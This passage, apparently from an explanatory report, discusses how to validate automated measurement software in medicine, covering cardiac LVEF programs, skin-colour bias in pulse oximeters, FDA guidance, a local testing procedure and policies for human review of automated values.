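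Another part comes from how the measured quantity is defined. When Hadler and colleagues counted the papillary muscles as muscle instead of as part of the cavity, Medis overestimated the emptied volume by 12 ml in patients with thickened hearts and underestimated their LVEF by 5.7 points. Medis has a tool for marking these muscles, but a person has to adjust each case, and the investigators could not export its results in bulk. A hospital that doesn't use the tool could get the same error.

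When all patients were pooled, every program stayed within the study's tolerance on every measurement. That tolerance was based on the variation between readers in 30 cases, and only about 68% of the individual differences had to fall within it. Results were worse in diseased hearts. Among the 31 patients with dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart is stretched and weak, cvi42's bias for the volume of the full left ventricle was 6.7 ml, compared with 0.5 ml overall. The standard deviation of its differences for the emptied volume was 13.8 ml, compared with 7.9 ml overall. Each program exceeded the tolerance on at least one measurement in this group and at least one among the 30 patients with thickened hearts. These groups are small, but they include the patients whose treatment is most likely to depend on the result.

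All these figures exclude four further scans because their automated outlines were nonsensical. One patient had a large blood clot inside the ventricle and another had very large papillary muscles. In the other two, a program had skipped good slices from the middle of the heart. All the scans came from Siemens machines, so the study can't show how the programs perform on other makes. Hadler and colleagues call their results a snapshot because manufacturers often retrain their programs.

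### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

An average can also hide an error that affects one group of patients, as happened with the pulse oximeter. This device shines light through a fingertip and estimates how much oxygen the arterial blood carries, as a percentage of the maximum. The reference standard is a sample of blood from an artery.

In a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements. In their Michigan hospital data, when the oximeter read 92% to 96%, the arterial value was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. A doctor who relied on the oximeter would have missed a dangerous lack of oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. The study used recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour. Comparing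 one oximeter with another would probably not have revealed the problem, because both would tend to make the same error. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* cites the study as background to the US regulator's response.

A validation study can miss such an error if it pools all participants. Makers usually report the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which combines bias and scatter. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points in every group, but the oximeter also reads 3 points too high on average in the 15% of participants with the darkest skin. The root-mean-square error is 3.4 points in that group and 1.5 in the rest. It is 1.9 for all participants together, which looks acceptable.

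The first reports of the problem with pulse oximeters are nearly 40 years old, according to a critique by Lipnick and colleagues summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The FDA issued a safety warning in 2021. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* records two expert meetings and a discussion paper before the agency issued draft guidance in January 2025. In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to test more people, grade their skin tone by eye on the ten-step Monk scale, and also measure it objectively, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The tests include laboratory studies in which investigators lower volunteers' oxygen levels in a controlled way. Undark (2025) reports that the FDA also proposed a public list of the oximeters that pass, and a 30-day review for existing models whose makers submit new data.

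The guidance is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for the coming year, which means the agency will publish it if resources permit. Until then, the 2013 guidance applies. Some manufacturers have not waited for the final version. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) describes a newly cleared sensor with a stated root-mean-square error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. This figure is reassuring if it holds for each skin-tone group separately.

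### What regulators ask of measuring software

The main US document on software that takes measurements from images is FDA's *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022), which the agency still lists as final guidance. Its recommendations to manufacturers are not binding. It covers quantities such as volumes and diameters but excludes ordered grades such as BI-RADS.

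Manufacturers should define the quantity being measured, choose a reference standard, and set their acceptance criteria before comparing the results against those criteria. The FDA sets no universal pass mark, because the uses of such software vary too much. One of its example criteria is a bias below 10% for lesions between 3 and 20 mm, checked against phantoms. The manufacturer should state the uncertainty across the whole range of values, in the units of the measurement and preferably on the screen. A heart program might then display "40%, give or take 9 points" instead of the "40%" that most now display. The FDA notes that tests under controlled conditions will probably understate the uncertainty in everyday use.

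The instructions should list the images and scanner settings the program accepts, the quality checks users must make, the training they need and the program's common failures. The FDA expects stronger evidence when users cannot correct the output. It reasons that an expert who reviews each value will probably catch gross errors but may miss a modest error or a small bias.

In January 2025 the FDA added draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general. In it, the FDA asks for results broken down by sex, age, race, disease severity, site and equipment, and for test data from sites that did not supply the training data. If clinicians set the reference standard, the manufacturer should report how much their judgements varied. The manufacturer should also explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it sells. Taylor reports that finalising this guidance is one of the FDA's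 top priorities for the year from October 2026. According to OR Manager (2025), the FDA had already finalised separate recommendations on using change control plans to update products on the market. Manufacturers use these plans to describe future changes in advance, so a clinic should expect its software to change.

### Testing the software locally

None of these documents gives a clinic a full procedure. For a heart ultrasound department that wants to use automated LVEF, a reasonable one would be:

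1. Set the pass mark before measuring anything. It should cover bias, scatter and failures. For example, the whole 95% confidence interval for the bias must lie within 2 points of zero, the limits of agreement must be narrow enough for the decisions the clinic makes, and the software must give a usable value in at least 95% of patients.
2. Take about 150 consecutive patients, including those with poor images and irregular rhythms. If the differences have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, as in the pooled studies described earlier, this gives the bias to within about 1.1 points. Add extra patients from each scanner and from any important group that is rare in the sample, and analyse them separately. Fifteen patients from one scanner give its bias only to within about 3.7 points.
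3. Have two readers measure every scan without seeing the automated value or each other's. The clinic then knows how far its own readers differ, which no published study can tell it. In about 30 patients, a second sonographer should repeat the scan, so that the test includes variation in the recording.
4. Compare the results with the pass mark. A steady bias may be correctable, but wide scatter is not, and the clinic may have to limit the software to the scanners or patients for which it passed.
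5. Require a second, independent measurement near a treatment threshold. If the software's own error has a standard deviation of 4.7 points, a true LVEF on the other side of 35% becomes unlikely (roughly 5%) only when the automated value is below 27% or above 43%.
6. Decide in advance what happens when reader and software disagree by more than, say, 10 points or fall on opposite sides of a threshold. A third person should measure the scan without knowing either value. Averaging the two is a bad rule for large disagreements, because if one value is a blunder, the average is half a blunder.
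7. Keep 100 stored scans and run them again after every update. Any change in the values must come from the new version. To catch changes in scanners, staff or patients, have readers independently measure about 30 new scans a month. One month's sample gives the bias to within 2.5 points and three months' to within 1.4, so a small drift will take a while to show.

The fifth step can take a lot of work. If LVEFs in a heart failure clinic average 40% with a standard deviation of 12 points, nearly half the patients will fall between 27% and 43%. In a general clinic with an average of 55% and the same standard deviation, about one in seven will.

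Even a careful local test can miss rare failures. In the MRI study, 4 of 350 scans produced nonsensical values. At that rate, a sample of 150 scans has an 18% chance of including no such failure.

### Settling one disagreement

Suppose the software gives a patient an LVEF of 33% and the reader gives 41%, on either side of the 35% threshold for a defibrillator. If the differences between software and reader have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, about 23% of patients will have a gap of at least 8 points, so this gap doesn't show that either value is a gross error. The average of the two values is 37%, but its standard error is 3.3 points, so there is still about a one in four chance that the true LVEF is 35% or less.

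The volumes are more informative. The software and the reader both measured the full chamber at 150 ml, but the software measured the emptied chamber at 100 ml and the reader measured it at 88 ml. A third cardiologist should therefore look at that part of the recording without knowing which outline is the software's and which is the reader's. If one outline comes from a frame before the heart had finished contracting, or from an unusual beat, its value is wrong and the other can be used, provided that outline is sound.

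If both outlines are plausible because the heart wall is faint, another reading of the same video would only add another opinion. The patient needs a better image, either a new ultrasound with a contrast agent that makes the edge of the chamber visible or an MRI scan. If an MRI is done, the cardiologist should use its value, because it does not depend on the faint ultrasound image. An MRI value of 45% would put the patient clearly above the threshold, but 36% would leave the answer uncertain, because even on MRI the differences in LVEF between program and expert had a standard deviation of about 4 points. The cardiologist would then have to consider other factors, such as the patient's symptoms and whether LVEF is still improving with drugs.

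### Who checks the value?

A clinic can have a reader confirm every automated value, have a reader check only the values that a rule flags as doubtful, or let the software report alone. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices based on generative AI (FDA, 2026). Its discussion paper sorts these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The same two criteria are a sensible way for a clinic to choose among the three policies for measurement software.

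Having a person confirm every value has the most evidence behind it. In the EchoNet, AI-ECHO and AI ECHO INSIGHT trials, a person could change any automated result before it became final, and European regulators require a pathologist to accept or reject each of the liver program's scores. The weakness of this approach is that the automated value can sway the person checking it. When shown a wrong suggestion, even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were right only 46% of the time. Brady and colleagues add that tired or short-staffed radiologists may be more prone to accept wrong values.

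If readers check only the flagged values, they have time to measure those scans from scratch. Suppose 20 of 1,000 automated values are badly wrong, and a rule based on image quality, nearness to a threshold and change since the last visit flags 200 scans, including 15 of the 20. Suppose also that readers correct a wrong value 46% of the time when they see it, and always find the error when they measure from scratch.

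| Policy | Scans a reader handles | Wrong values that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reader confirms every value | 1,000 | 11 |
| Reader confirms flagged values | 200 | 13 |
| Reader measures flagged scans from scratch | 200 | 5 |
| Software reports alone | 0 | 20 |

Under these invented figures, independently measuring a fifth of the scans catches more errors than glancing at all of them. But if the flag caught only 5 of the 20 errors, 15 would get through, and confirming every value would be safer. A clinic can estimate how many errors its rule misses only by having readers also measure a random sample of unflagged scans. None of the trials described here tested this policy for measurements, so the case for it rests more on reasoning than on results.

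Letting the software report alone makes most sense when no expert is available or when an error would do little harm. One example is dating second-trimester pregnancies in clinics without a sonographer. Automatic blood pressure cuffs already work without a reader, after passing a demanding standard test. Pulse oximeters do too, but an error that depended on skin colour persisted for decades while staff acted on the readings. Brady and colleagues therefore call for closer monitoring when software works autonomously. Present evidence does not support reporting LVEF without a reader near a treatment threshold, where the error is large and the decision serious.
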